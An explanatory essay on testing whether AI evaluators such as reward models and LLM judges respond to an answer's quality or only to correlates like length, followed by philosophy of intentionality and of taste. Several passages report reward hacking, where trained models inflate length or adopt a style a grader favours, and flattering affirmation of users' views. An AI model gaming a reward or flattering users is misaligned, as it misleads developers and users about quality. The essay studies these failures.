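# Testing whether an AI system's value judgments respond to the things they are about

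## What is tested, and why agreement with human ratings does not settle it

AI systems now score answers, grade essays, rank other AI systems and tell people whether a poem is good. An evaluator is any learned system that outputs a judgment of value, whether as a score, a ranking, a verdict or a stated preference. The object is whatever the judgment is about. When an evaluator judges an answer to a question, the object includes both the answer and the question, because the same paragraph can answer one question well and fail to answer another.

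An object's relevant features are those that bear on its value by the standard in use, such as the truth of a factual answer. Associations are features that tend to accompany value but do not themselves make the object better, such as length, a confident tone or a famous author's name. A judgment can depend on either kind, and it is often hard to tell which from the judgment alone. A test of responsiveness checks whether an evaluator's judgments change when relevant features change and stay the same when only associations change.

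### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a request (the prompt) and a response to it, and returns a number (the score). *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual design as a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with an extra output layer that produces the score. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a reward model might give one explanation 2.1 and another 0.7. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, here 1.4, is the reward gap.

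An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, and it needs no special training for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers to a question about how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. The first answer repeated itself about the money supply, while the second gave worked examples on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 chose the second and explained why. Judges can also grade a single answer, with or without a reference solution.

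The third kind is an ordinary assistant giving an opinion. A user pastes a poem into a chat and asks whether it is good, and the assistant replies that the imagery is fresh but the last stanza is weak. That opinion may depend on the poem, but it may also depend on the user's remark that she spent a year writing it, or on the name Emily Dickinson at the bottom.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

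Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. To turn scores into predictions about such choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort, including sports matches. In words: the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the reward gap. It is one half when the gap is zero and approaches certainty as the gap grows. In symbols, with r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x:

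P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and the gap of 1.4 in the example above gives 80%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log P(preferred response beats the other) over all the pairs. A pair adds almost nothing to this average when the model scores the preferred response far higher, and a lot when it scores the other response far higher. The average does not include people's reasons for their choices. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trace a common failure to an objective that does not require the model to separate what drives quality from what merely correlates with it.

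### A scorer that counts words

Suppose that in 80 of 100 preference pairs, the better answer is also the longer one. A scorer that only counts words agrees with people on those 80 pairs and is wrong on the other 20.

Bradley-Terry training can produce such a scorer. If raters prefer the longer answer 80% of the time and a model can only tell which answer is longer, the loss is lowest when the model always scores the longer answer higher by log 4, about 1.39. This corresponds to a predicted probability of 80% that raters prefer the longer answer, and it lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.50. A model that reached the same loss by checking facts would do no better on the training objective.

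Testing more pairs from the same source does not expose the problem. With 10,000 pairs, the word counter would get about 8,000 right, and the margin of error around its 80% would shrink from roughly eight percentage points to less than one, but the result still would not show why the scorer agrees with the human ratings. Comparing average scores does not expose it either. If the longer answer in each pair has 200 words and the shorter one has 100, the better answers average 180 points and the worse ones 120. A tester would conclude that quality adds 60 points, although the scorer only counts words. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that if helpful answers tend to be longer in the test data, a comparison of averages mixes the effects of helpfulness and length, however much data there is.

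A tester who already suspects that the system favors longer answers can check by sorting the existing pairs by length. The system is right on all 80 pairs where the better answer is longer and wrong on all 20 where it is shorter. This check works only if the tester suspects the right feature and the set includes pairs where the better answer is shorter. If the better answer had been longer in all 100 pairs, sorting them would have revealed nothing. Sorting by length also doesn't test for other features that nobody thought of.

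An intervention gets around the first difficulty, because the tester makes the missing cases. Take a correct answer of 200 words, replace its facts with falsehoods while keeping the word count, and score it again: still 200. Take a good answer of 100 words and repeat every sentence: the score doubles. Two edits settle what a million more pairs would not. (Real edits seldom change one thing only, so estimating the causal effect of a feature on a score takes more care than this.)

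*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always choosing the longer response matched the labels in three preference datasets 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. The paper's reward models, trained on the same data, reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%, so they had learned something besides length. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Most of their confident mistakes were cases where the longer response was the wrong choice, which are the same cases that a rule based only on length gets wrong.

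Length is the easiest association to measure, but not the only one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models repeatedly on different portions of PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 chat models, and compared their performance on each pair with and without that pair in the training data. Performance depended most on which chat model had written a response, which the reward models could pick up only from its style. On unseen pairs, performance dropped substantially when people had rejected a response from a generally favoured chat model. These pairs correspond to the 20 out of 100 described earlier.

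The strength of such associations varies a good deal between datasets. *PIKA* (2025) reports that, across 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, the longest candidate won for only 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Length and reward had a mild correlation of 0.31. Length evidently did not dominate in that dataset, but the correlation does not show how much of the association came from length itself and how much from the extra content in longer answers.

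### Agreement figures in practice

Agreement with people remains the usual check on LLM judges, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) observes. The simplest measure, set out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers often collect expert ratings on a convenient sample and, if agreement clears a threshold, let the judge replace the experts from then on. The paper objects that high agreement does not show that the judge is rating the same thing as the experts.

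Zheng and colleagues reported the figure that did most to establish the practice. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs of answers where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 matched the users' votes 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%.

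Those last three figures are close together, but the same three judges differed widely when the same researchers ran an intervention on them. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. Claude and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The agreement figures are close partly because they leave out ties and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers. With those counted, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and the other two 53% and 54%. All three models are long out of date and 23 is a small sample. Still, nobody could have predicted a difference of 21 to two from agreement rates of 84% and 87%.

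A predictor can also match many human ratings without reading for meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that used only surface form, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Random guessing would match 50% and GPT-4 matched 85%, so a good part of that gap can be closed without understanding the answers, though the two studies did not use exactly the same selection of votes. Under Chen and colleagues' account, human votes should be harder to reproduce from surface form than labels that only record how each answer was produced, but they found the opposite. They cannot tell whether their account is incomplete or whether human preference on this task is itself largely a preference for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a reason to take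 the second possibility seriously, which is that people often favour detailed answers, and these tend to be longer.

Human raters have biases too. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively worded text, and both people and LLM judges shift towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. A judge that shares these biases with its raters will agree with them more often as a result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) concludes more broadly that correlation with human judgments can validate a judge only if those judgments are valid, which researchers have mostly assumed.

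### The two requirements

Responsiveness requires both sensitivity and invariance. A judgment is sensitive if it changes when a relevant feature of the object changes, and invariant if it stays the same when only associations change. The word counter fails both requirements, because falsehoods don't change its score and padding raises it.

A scorer should be tested for both invariance and sensitivity, meaning that its verdict should stay the same when an edit is irrelevant and change when an edit matters. Invariance tests use edits that are easier to make, such as reformatting an answer or swapping the order of two candidates, but a scorer that answers 7 to everything would pass all of them. Sensitivity tests are also insufficient alone, because a scorer that changes its verdict after any edit would pass them.

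| Scorer | Agreement on the 100 pairs | Padding without new content | False statements swapped in, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 80% | Score rises | No change |
| Always answers 7 | None, every pair is a tie | No change | No change |
| Scores on content, misjudges 20 pairs | 80% | No change | Score falls |

Chen and colleagues put the two requirements into numbers. Let J(x) be the verdict on object x, and let T be an edit. Then:

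S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)), over edits that leave the correct verdict as it was

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)), over edits that change the correct verdict

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity, and neither rate limits the other. The constant scorer has S = 1 and R = 0, and the scorer that always flips has S = 0 and R = 1. Both scorers average one half, as does a judge that scores 50% on each rate, so the two rates have to be kept separate.

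They then measured both for seven LLM judges that decided whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An edit might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, or delete the "may". Three human annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided which edits made the claim stronger. The harmless edits changed formatting, register or word order. With each judge's threshold set so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that strengthened the claim. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of the harmless edits and responded to 9.3% of the strengthening ones, which puts it close to the scorer that always answers 7. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%.

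These numbers cover a single standard. The seven judges are small or low-cost models, so the strongest models may do better. The study excluded edits to length because the annotators could not agree on whether they were harmless. Still, the result shows that judges people use can have good invariance figures and poor sensitivity.

### Responsiveness and accuracy

An evaluator can respond to the right features and still judge poorly because it weighs them badly. For example, an essay grader might work to a standard that names argument, evidence and spelling. It ignores the student's name and the typeface, and changes its mark whenever one of the three named features changes, but it takes off thirty points for a misspelling and two for a missing argument. In the extreme case, a grader could add points for every false statement. R as defined above would count that as sensitivity, since it includes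 any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

The word counter is the reverse case, since it is right 80% of the time but does not respond to the things it judges. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of accuracy if the ratings are sound, and a test of responsiveness cannot replace that evidence. A system with bad weights needs better calibration, but calibration would not fix a scorer that only counts words, because it doesn't weigh the relevant considerations at all.

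A scorer that is accurate but not responsive can also lose its accuracy when the data change. Srivastava and colleagues base their method on the assumption that the link between relevant features and quality stays fixed when the raters or the writers of the answers change, while links with other features may not. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a public reward-model test set whose builders tried to control for length. The word counter, which picks the longer response and was right on 80 of the first 100 pairs, would be right on only about 40% of the pairs in RewardBench.

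### What depends on the answer

Developers use reward models to train language models to produce responses that score highly. If the score tracks a feature that merely tends to accompany good responses, training produces more of that feature, which is called reward hacking. In one of the settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, training against a learned reward increased the average response from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained models on a reward that measured only closeness to a target length, and these did about as well as models trained on the learned reward. They won 56% of comparisons with the starting model in one setting and 64% in another, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and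 may themselves favour longer responses, so part of the apparent success may come from the judges.

Rankings of AI models have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the MT-Bench gain must reflect better answers, since a model without such training answers questions clumsily, but the researchers think a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly. A developer who knows which style the grader rates highly can therefore raise a model's ranking by training it on that style.

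Verhoeven and colleagues list excessive affirmation of the user's view among the signs of a faulty reward model, so an assistant may praise a poem more because the user clearly hopes for praise than because of the poem itself. A poem written last week usually has no human ratings to compare with the assistant's opinion, and the most direct check is to change the poem, or what the user says about it, and ask again.

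## When a response is about an object and when it is only caused by one

Changing a poem and asking an AI system for its opinion again shows whether the poem affects the opinion, but not whether the opinion is about the poem, because a response can have causes that it isn't about. For example, a sleepless night can make a man irritated with his friends. The night causes his irritation, but the irritation is about his friends. Philosophers call aboutness intentionality (the word has nothing to do with doing things on purpose), and they call what a mental state is about its intentional object. They worked out the difference between objects and causes mainly for emotions.

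### Pride in a house

In *Of pride and humility; their objects and causes*, a section of Book 2 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that when a man is proud of his beautiful house, the house causes the pride but the man himself is its object. Pride and humility are opposites, and both have the self as their object. If thinking of oneself were enough to cause pride, it would cause an equal amount of humility and the two would cancel out, so the cause must be something else. Hume divides this cause into a quality, the beauty, and a subject that has the quality, the house as the man's own property. Both are needed, because people aren't proud of a stranger's beautiful house, or of their own house if it has nothing to recommend it.

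In Hume's sequence, the idea of the house causes the pride, which then turns the man's attention to himself. With other passions, the cause and the object can be the same. Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, gives the example of fearing injury in a fall, where the expected harm both causes the fear and is what the person fears.

Hume holds that the object of pride is always the self. In *The Simple Duality*, Qu describes a family of readings on which something outside the feeling makes this so. On one of them, pride is about the self because it reliably turns attention there. This is too permissive as a general test, because a toothache that always reminds a man of his dentist is not about the dentist. Cohon likewise finds Hume's account too broad when Hume extends it to moral approval. Qu objects instead that these readings make the link contingent, whereas Hume calls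 it "absolutely impossible" for pride to have any other object. If Qu is right, pride has the self as its object by definition. A definition like this can't settle what a verdict such as "this is good" is about, since that verdict could be about anything.

Hume also wrote that being angry has no more reference to an object than being thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall. Some commentators take this to mean that anger is not about anything. Qu reads it as the narrower claim that anger is not a copy of anything, and so cannot be true or false. On Qu's reading, a response can be directed at a thing without describing it.

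### Kenny's criteria and a short-tempered leader

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny discussed the distinction in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). A. J. Ellis, in *Causes and Objects of Emotions* (1970), identifies two criteria for it in the book and rejects both. According to one, people first ask what a man is afraid of, which gives the object, and then why he fears it, which gives the cause. Ellis gives depression as a counterexample. If someone asks why a man is so depressed, the answer may be a lack of iron. That is a cause, though nobody has yet said what he is depressed about, and he may not be depressed about anything.

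Kenny's other criterion concerns what the person believes. In a sentence of the form "A felt such-and-such because p", p gives the object of the emotion if the sentence could be true only if A believed p. Otherwise, p gives the cause. A man can be melancholic because of liver trouble he doesn't know he has, so the liver trouble is a cause.

Ellis replies with a story about a wartime leader who learns that he has lost another position, apparently through his generals' incompetence. Hours later he sees his secretary standing about and flies into a rage. Someone consoles the secretary by explaining that the generals' incompetence has been making the leader short-tempered. The leader is angry with the secretary, so the incompetence is only a cause of his anger. But the explanation would be false if he did not believe his generals were incompetent, so Kenny's test would classify the incompetence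 as the object.

Kenny might say that the sentence could still be true in another way. The incompetence may be losing the leader the war, and the state of the war may upset him whatever he thinks of his generals. Ellis points out that, by the same reasoning, sentences that name an object could also be true without the belief, so the belief would not be necessary for either kind. Kenny also can't treat "object" as a technical term that his criterion introduces, because one must already know whether the sentence was meant to name a cause or an object to decide whether to withdraw it when the belief turns out to be missing.

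In another version of the story, the leader hears the news and immediately shouts at the secretary. He could be described as angry with the secretary, or as angry about the generals and taking it out on the secretary. Ellis thinks either description will do, and that choosing one might distort the situation. He concludes that people can only sometimes draw this distinction, and that there is no general criterion for drawing it.

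The story is a counterexample to only half of Kenny's test. It shows that a person can believe p, and respond because of that belief, without the response being about p. It does not describe anyone whose emotion has an object he is unaware of. Ignorance of p is therefore still good evidence that a response is not about p, but awareness of p does little to prove that it is. For example, a critic who has never seen the author's name cannot be responding to it, but one who has seen it may be responding to the name, the poem or both.

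### Shargel's criterion

Daniel Shargel (2014), in *Emotions without objects*, proposes that a mental state has a particular object only if it influences thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object. For example, Sam sees a pen on her desk and believes that there is a pen there. Seeing the pen caused the belief, but that alone does not make it a belief about a pen. It also has to play a special role in what she thinks and does about pens. If it affected her dealings with pencils in exactly the same way, there would be no reason to credit her with a belief about a pen, as opposed to a writing implement. In a conference abstract, Shargel adds that a state can pass this test even when its object does not exist, as when a child who believes in a monster under the bed behaves differently around the bed.

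The criterion starts from how people explain each other's behavior and does not rest on any particular theory of intentionality. Knowing that Jane believes something doesn't help predict what she will do unless one also knows what she believes.

Shargel thinks that emotions fail the test. His main evidence is an experiment that the psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues published in 2000. Participants described events that had made them angry, sad or happy, then estimated how common various events were, such as how many of 20,000 drivers would be sharply cut off by another driver that day. The order of the tasks made it plain that the estimates had nothing to do with the events they had described. The researchers also measured how willing each participant was to make mental effort. Those who disliked effort gave higher estimates for events that matched their emotion, so that angry people,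 for instance, expected more offences, while those who liked effort gave lower estimates for matching events.

If people consulted a feeling only when they thought it concerned the question in front of them, a careful person would show no bias, and a slightly careless one would show a small bias in the direction of the feeling. The second group's result is surprising because their bias went in the opposite direction. DeSteno and colleagues argue that the feeling affects the judgment automatically, and that people who notice this try to correct for it without knowing how much to correct. Shargel concludes that anger by itself makes everything offensive seem more offensive, whoever provoked it. On this view, a separate, effortful correction then confines anger's effects to one person, and people mistake the result for an emotion with an object.

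Shargel has an explanation for the cases that look worst for his account. In one, David is typing when he notices a huge spider and runs away. On his account, fear has made David more sensitive to danger in general, but the spider is the only dangerous-looking thing in the room. David runs from the spider in particular because he wants to avoid harm and believes the spider could harm him. Fear strengthens that desire without being directed at the spider, much as hunger strengthens a desire for ice cream without being directed at ice cream.

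Someone who thinks emotions have objects can accept the experiment and call the general effect a side effect. On this view, Susan's anger at Janet mainly affects how she treats Janet, but it also makes her irritable with everyone else. Shargel grants that this may be the most persuasive defence and that it is hard to refute decisively. He replies that his account needs two processes, a general emotion and a correction, while his opponents need a third that explains nothing more.

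That answer is weak because the participants estimated the frequency of unrelated events, so the experiment could detect general effects of anger but not effects specific to the person who had caused it. Parsimony favours the simpler theory only if both theories explain the same facts, and whether they do is disputed. For example, an apology from Janet may end Susan's anger when the same apology from a bystander would not. Shargel could attribute this difference to Susan's desires and beliefs about Janet. But then part of the episode is still about Janet, and much of the remaining disagreement is over whether that part belongs to the anger.

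The criterion holds whichever side is right about emotions. Even Shargel says that judgments, unlike emotions, normally influence behaviour in line with their content.

### Rain and life satisfaction

The best-known experiments on how feelings affect unrelated judgments are in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In one, 61 undergraduates vividly described a recent happy or sad event and then judged how satisfied they were with their lives. The other had 84 participants and took place on sunny or rainy days. Simonsohn (2015) describes its procedure in *Rain & Happiness*. A research assistant telephoned University of Illinois students, either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey period or on two days within a rainy spell. At the start of the call, she said nothing about the weather, mentioned it in passing, or said that the researchers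 were interested in it. She then asked about life satisfaction and then about current mood.

When the interviewer had not mentioned the weather, students rated their lives on a scale from 1 to 10 at an average of 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. When she had drawn attention to the weather, the difference disappeared. The question was about the students' lives, but the authors' interpretation is that the rain affected some of the answers by lowering students' moods, and that students who could blame the rain for their low mood did not count that mood against their lives.

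The experiment with remembered events suggests that the students' lower ratings did not come simply from thinking of worse things. Schwarz and Clore (2003), looking back on the study, say that its design favoured theories on which the content of people's thoughts drives the judgment. A student who has just described a sad event has that event in mind. If that content had lowered the ratings, blaming the feeling on something else should not have raised them, but doing so removed the effect of the bad mood.

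The size of the weather effect has not held up. The original study had 84 people in six conditions, or 14 in each if divided evenly, and found a very large gap of 1.7 points. Simonsohn compares it with the gap between people who married and people who were widowed in the past year, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect of weather in a sample of about a million Americans, even on days that were unusually cloudy or sunny for the season. One defence of the original is that the first sun of spring is special. Simonsohn answers that the students were less satisfied on the rainy days, not more satisfied on the sunny ones, and that those rainy days came several days into a wet spell.

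Simonsohn describes the effect of weather on life satisfaction in an Australian study with 90,000 observations as basically zero, but in the study itself, *Subjective wellbeing*, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015) report robust evidence of an effect. Both can be right, because a very small effect can be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Feddersen and colleagues compared the same people at different times and found that they reported higher life satisfaction when there was more sunlight and lower satisfaction when there was more wind. Weather had almost no such effect on their answers to narrower questions, such as how satisfied they were with their job or home, and the effects shrank as people gained experience with the survey. The researchers suggest that weather affects reported life satisfaction because judging one's whole life is hard. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make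 you happier* describes another study in which sunshine on the day of the interview was associated with higher satisfaction, while sunshine after the interview was not.

Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood, which the large surveys did not measure, and Simonsohn agrees that the surveys' results do not refute the theory. Experiments that change mood directly are a fairer test. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes one that induced good and bad moods and found little or no effect on what people reported about their work, health and personality. Job satisfaction may have been an exception, but the researchers tested many items separately, and some would have shown a difference by chance. The misattribution effect may well be real, but it is unlikely to be as large as 1.7 points out of ten.

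### The right cause by the wrong route

A response can depend on the right thing and still not count as being about it, because of how it was caused. Donald Davidson's "Freedom to Act" (1973) gives the standard example, which concerns intentional action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson despaired of saying in general what the right kind of chain would be.

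The same thing can happen with a verdict. Suppose a judge at a wine show tastes a mouldy wine. The mould gives him a brief headache, the headache puts him in a bad mood, and he marks the wine two out of twenty. The wine deserves that mark, and its fault caused it. The headache is gone by the next glass, so it doesn't affect the marks he gives other wines. A clean bottle of the same wine would have scored higher. Even so, the mark is not a verdict on the taste, because he gave it out of bad temper.

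One reply is that the cause must produce the response directly, with no headache or attack of nerves in between. But ordinary tasting also involves many steps in the mouth and brain, so this reply works only if we can already tell acceptable steps from unacceptable ones, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

Christopher Peacocke offered a better reply in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). In a normal case, the details of the response depend on the details of the cause. A climber who lets go on purpose can do it slowly or with one hand, depending on what he intends, but nerves loosen his grip in the same way whatever he intends. A competent taster's mark likewise varies with the kind and degree of the fault, whereas the man with the headache would miss any fault that does not give him a headache.

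This handles both examples, but not cases where an intermediary passes on all the detail. A neurologist might read the climber's intention and stimulate his muscles to match. The movement would match the climber's intention in every detail, yet it looks like the neurologist's action. Peacocke excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. That seems reasonable, but sensitivity to detail does not explain the exclusion, and a mechanical device that did the same job might just be an artificial nerve.

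"Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision" (David Lewis, 1980) raises a difficulty for tests that vary the object. A man with healthy eyes looks at a scene. A censor would give him exactly the same experience if the scene were any different, but the scene is as it is and the censor never acts. A normal process produced the man's experience, but the experience does not depend on the scene. Lewis accepted that the man does not see, since he cannot tell one scene from another. Anyone who thinks that he does see must accept that varying the object can give the wrong answer about a healthy process.

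Ernest Sosa, in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), focuses on the ability itself. A response counts if it manifests the person's competence, as a glass manifests its fragility when it shatters on the floor but not when someone blows it up just before it lands. This gives the right answer about the climber and the wine judge. It helps less if someone doesn't already understand the process, because Sosa treats manifestation as basic and gives no method for recognising it.

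### When the candidates never come apart

A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at small lead pellets. In the ponds where its ancestors lived, small dark moving things were nearly always edible insects, so it is unclear whether the state that triggers the snap represents flies, food, or small dark moving things. If the state represents whatever reliably causes it, then it represents "flies or pellets", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, known as the disjunction problem, in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A theory of representation has to allow for error, so it needs a reason to exclude the "or pellets".

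The problem is worst when a detector is trained on data in which the object and a correlate always occur together. If the better answer is also the longer one in all 100 training pairs, a high score could represent "better" or "longer", and the pairs provide no evidence for one interpretation over the other.

Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state gets its content during a learning period. A child learns "cow" from cows, so when she later applies it to a horse on a dark night, she is wrong. Fodor replied that there is no principled way to say when learning stops. He added that a horse seen in the dark during the learning period would presumably have caused the same response, so even then the response was tied to anything that was either a cow or a horse in the dark. And if two features always occur together during learning, the learning period does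 not settle which one the state is about.

Other philosophers appeal to function. Ruth Millikan argues that a response's content depends on what had to be true for the response to do the job that explains its survival. Snapping helped frogs survive when it brought in food, so the state that triggers snapping represents food. Fodor objected that wherever all the flies are small dark things, selection for catching flies is also selection for catching small dark things. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) supplies an answer with the example of a sieve that lets only small balls through, where all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because colour plays no part in getting through.

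The distinction is sound, but it does not determine what the frog's response is about. Nutrition explains why snapping benefited the frog, and smallness and darkness explain why the frog snapped, so both made a causal difference. Karen Neander, who also explains content by function, holds that the response is about the small dark moving thing. A detector's function also determines what it is supposed to respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to. For example, a smoke alarm that only steam can set off still has the function of detecting smoke.

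Fodor's own solution compares how cows and horses cause "cow" thoughts. Horses cause them only because cows do, and cows would still cause them if horses didn't, so the thoughts are about cows. By the same test, the frog's response is about small dark things, rather than flies as most people expect. If flies turned white, the frog would ignore them but still snap at pellets, whereas a frog that stopped responding to small dark things would also miss the flies. Its response to flies therefore depends on its response to small dark things. The same reasoning could imply that the response is really about a pattern on the frog's retina.

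In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske suggested a way to stop this slide. A person can recognise a friend by her face, voice, walk or handwriting, and can learn new signs at any time. No fixed list of cues covers all these cases, but they all involve the same friend. This argument doesn't apply to a frog with one visual trigger or a detector that has learned a single cue.

Daniel Dennett doubts that the question of what a response is about always has an answer. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin in the same way as a quarter. He argues that whether it is now making mistakes or correctly detecting the local coin depends on what people are using it for. On his view, a test that separates two features after training shows which of them the detector responds to, but does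 not uncover a hidden fact about what it had represented all along.

### What each account would accept as evidence

Take the opinion that a certain poem is good, and suppose that the name of a famous poet stands under it.

| Account | Evidence that would bear on whether the opinion is about the poem |
|---|---|
| Kenny's belief test | The critic gives the opinion without having seen the name, which rules the name out |
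| Shargel's specific influence | The opinion affects what the critic says and does about this poem, and leaves other poems by the same poet alone |
| Schwarz and Clore's misattribution | Pointing out a passing mood, or its source, leaves the opinion unchanged |
| Peacocke's sensitivity to detail | Different changes to the text bring different and fitting changes in the opinion |
| Sosa's manifested competence | The opinion comes from the same abilities that the critic uses when reading well |
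| Millikan's function | The history of the critic's training shows which successes kept the response in place |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The critic still responds to good poems after losing the response to famous names |
| Dretske's many cues | The critic recognises good poems by different signs, including newly learned ones |

A judgment can be about something without responding to it. Suppose a critic's teachers rewarded him for picking out good poems, all of which carried a famous name, and he learned to read only the name. His training gives his verdicts the function of picking out good poems, yet he would praise a shopping list if it carried a famous name. Under a theory of function, his praise may still be about the poem, and mistaken. That would account for the content of his praise, but it would give no reason to think that he responds to poems.

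## Which features belong to the thing judged and which are associations

A critic who praises anything with a famous name under it is making a mistake only if the name is not part of what makes a poem good. The mistake is obvious when the critic praises a shopping list as a poem. It is less obvious with a sonnet, because a reader who knows that Shakespeare wrote it also knows how old its words are, and some of them would sound affected in a poem written last week. Anyone who tests an evaluator has to decide whether features like authorship bear on a work's quality before choosing which features to change. Philosophers of art have argued about such cases since the eighteenth century.

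### Hume, Kant and Alison

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), treats judging art as a skill that works only under the right conditions. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a large cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men had not seen the key, so their verdicts must have come from the wine itself. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as sensitive if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince the others.

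Even a man with a fine palate can't judge flavours when he has a fever. Judging art likewise takes a calm mind and proper attention to the work. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, and envy can reduce the praise a good one gets. These influences fade with time and distance, so Hume trusts the admiration that outlasts them. In Hume's time, readers in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier.

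Hume says a judge must be free from prejudice. Mason (2001), in *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity*, argues that Hume wants the judge to take up the point of view of the audience for whom the artist worked, rather than have no point of view. Her example is a portrait of a couple in ruffs and hooped skirts, painted for people who find such clothes splendid. A modern judge who finds them ridiculous has to imagine sharing that taste until he enjoys the portrait himself. On Mason's reading, it isn't enough for him to be pleased that the original audience would have liked it, because then he is responding to the audience and not to the portrait.

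Hume limits how far a judge should adopt the outlook of a work's original audience. He counts the inhumanity of Homer's heroes as a real defect in the poems, even though a judge who fully shared the ancient audience's outlook would presumably overlook it. Mason calls this a dilemma, because a judge who applies his own moral convictions seems prejudiced, while one who suspends them ignores what Hume considers a fault. She thinks Hume can escape it by separating innocent prejudices, such as a taste for ruffs, from harmful ones. A tester would still have to decide which kind of prejudice a given reaction reflects.

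Immanuel Kant required more detachment in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he held that pleasure in beauty is disinterested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains that such pleasure neither rests on a desire nor produces one by itself. Kant's example is a palace. A man may resent the vanity of the rulers who built it, or have no wish to live there, but neither attitude bears on whether it is beautiful. Someone who calls a thing beautiful also demands that other people agree, which he doesn't do when he says that he likes Canary wine. He could hardly demand this if his pleasure came from owning the thing, since the others don't own it.

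Archibald Alison, a Scottish clergyman, published his *Essays on the Nature and Principles of Taste* in the same year and gave the observer's mind a much larger role. In his theory, an object first raises a simple emotion such as cheerfulness or melancholy. A train of connected images and memories follows, each with its own fitting emotion, and the pleasure of beauty comes from the whole train. Alison's associations are links between ideas in someone's mind, not features of objects that tend to accompany value. He observed that people who fear thunder sometimes mistake the rumble of a cart for it. They find the noise sublime until they discover the cart, and then they laugh, although the sound has not changed.

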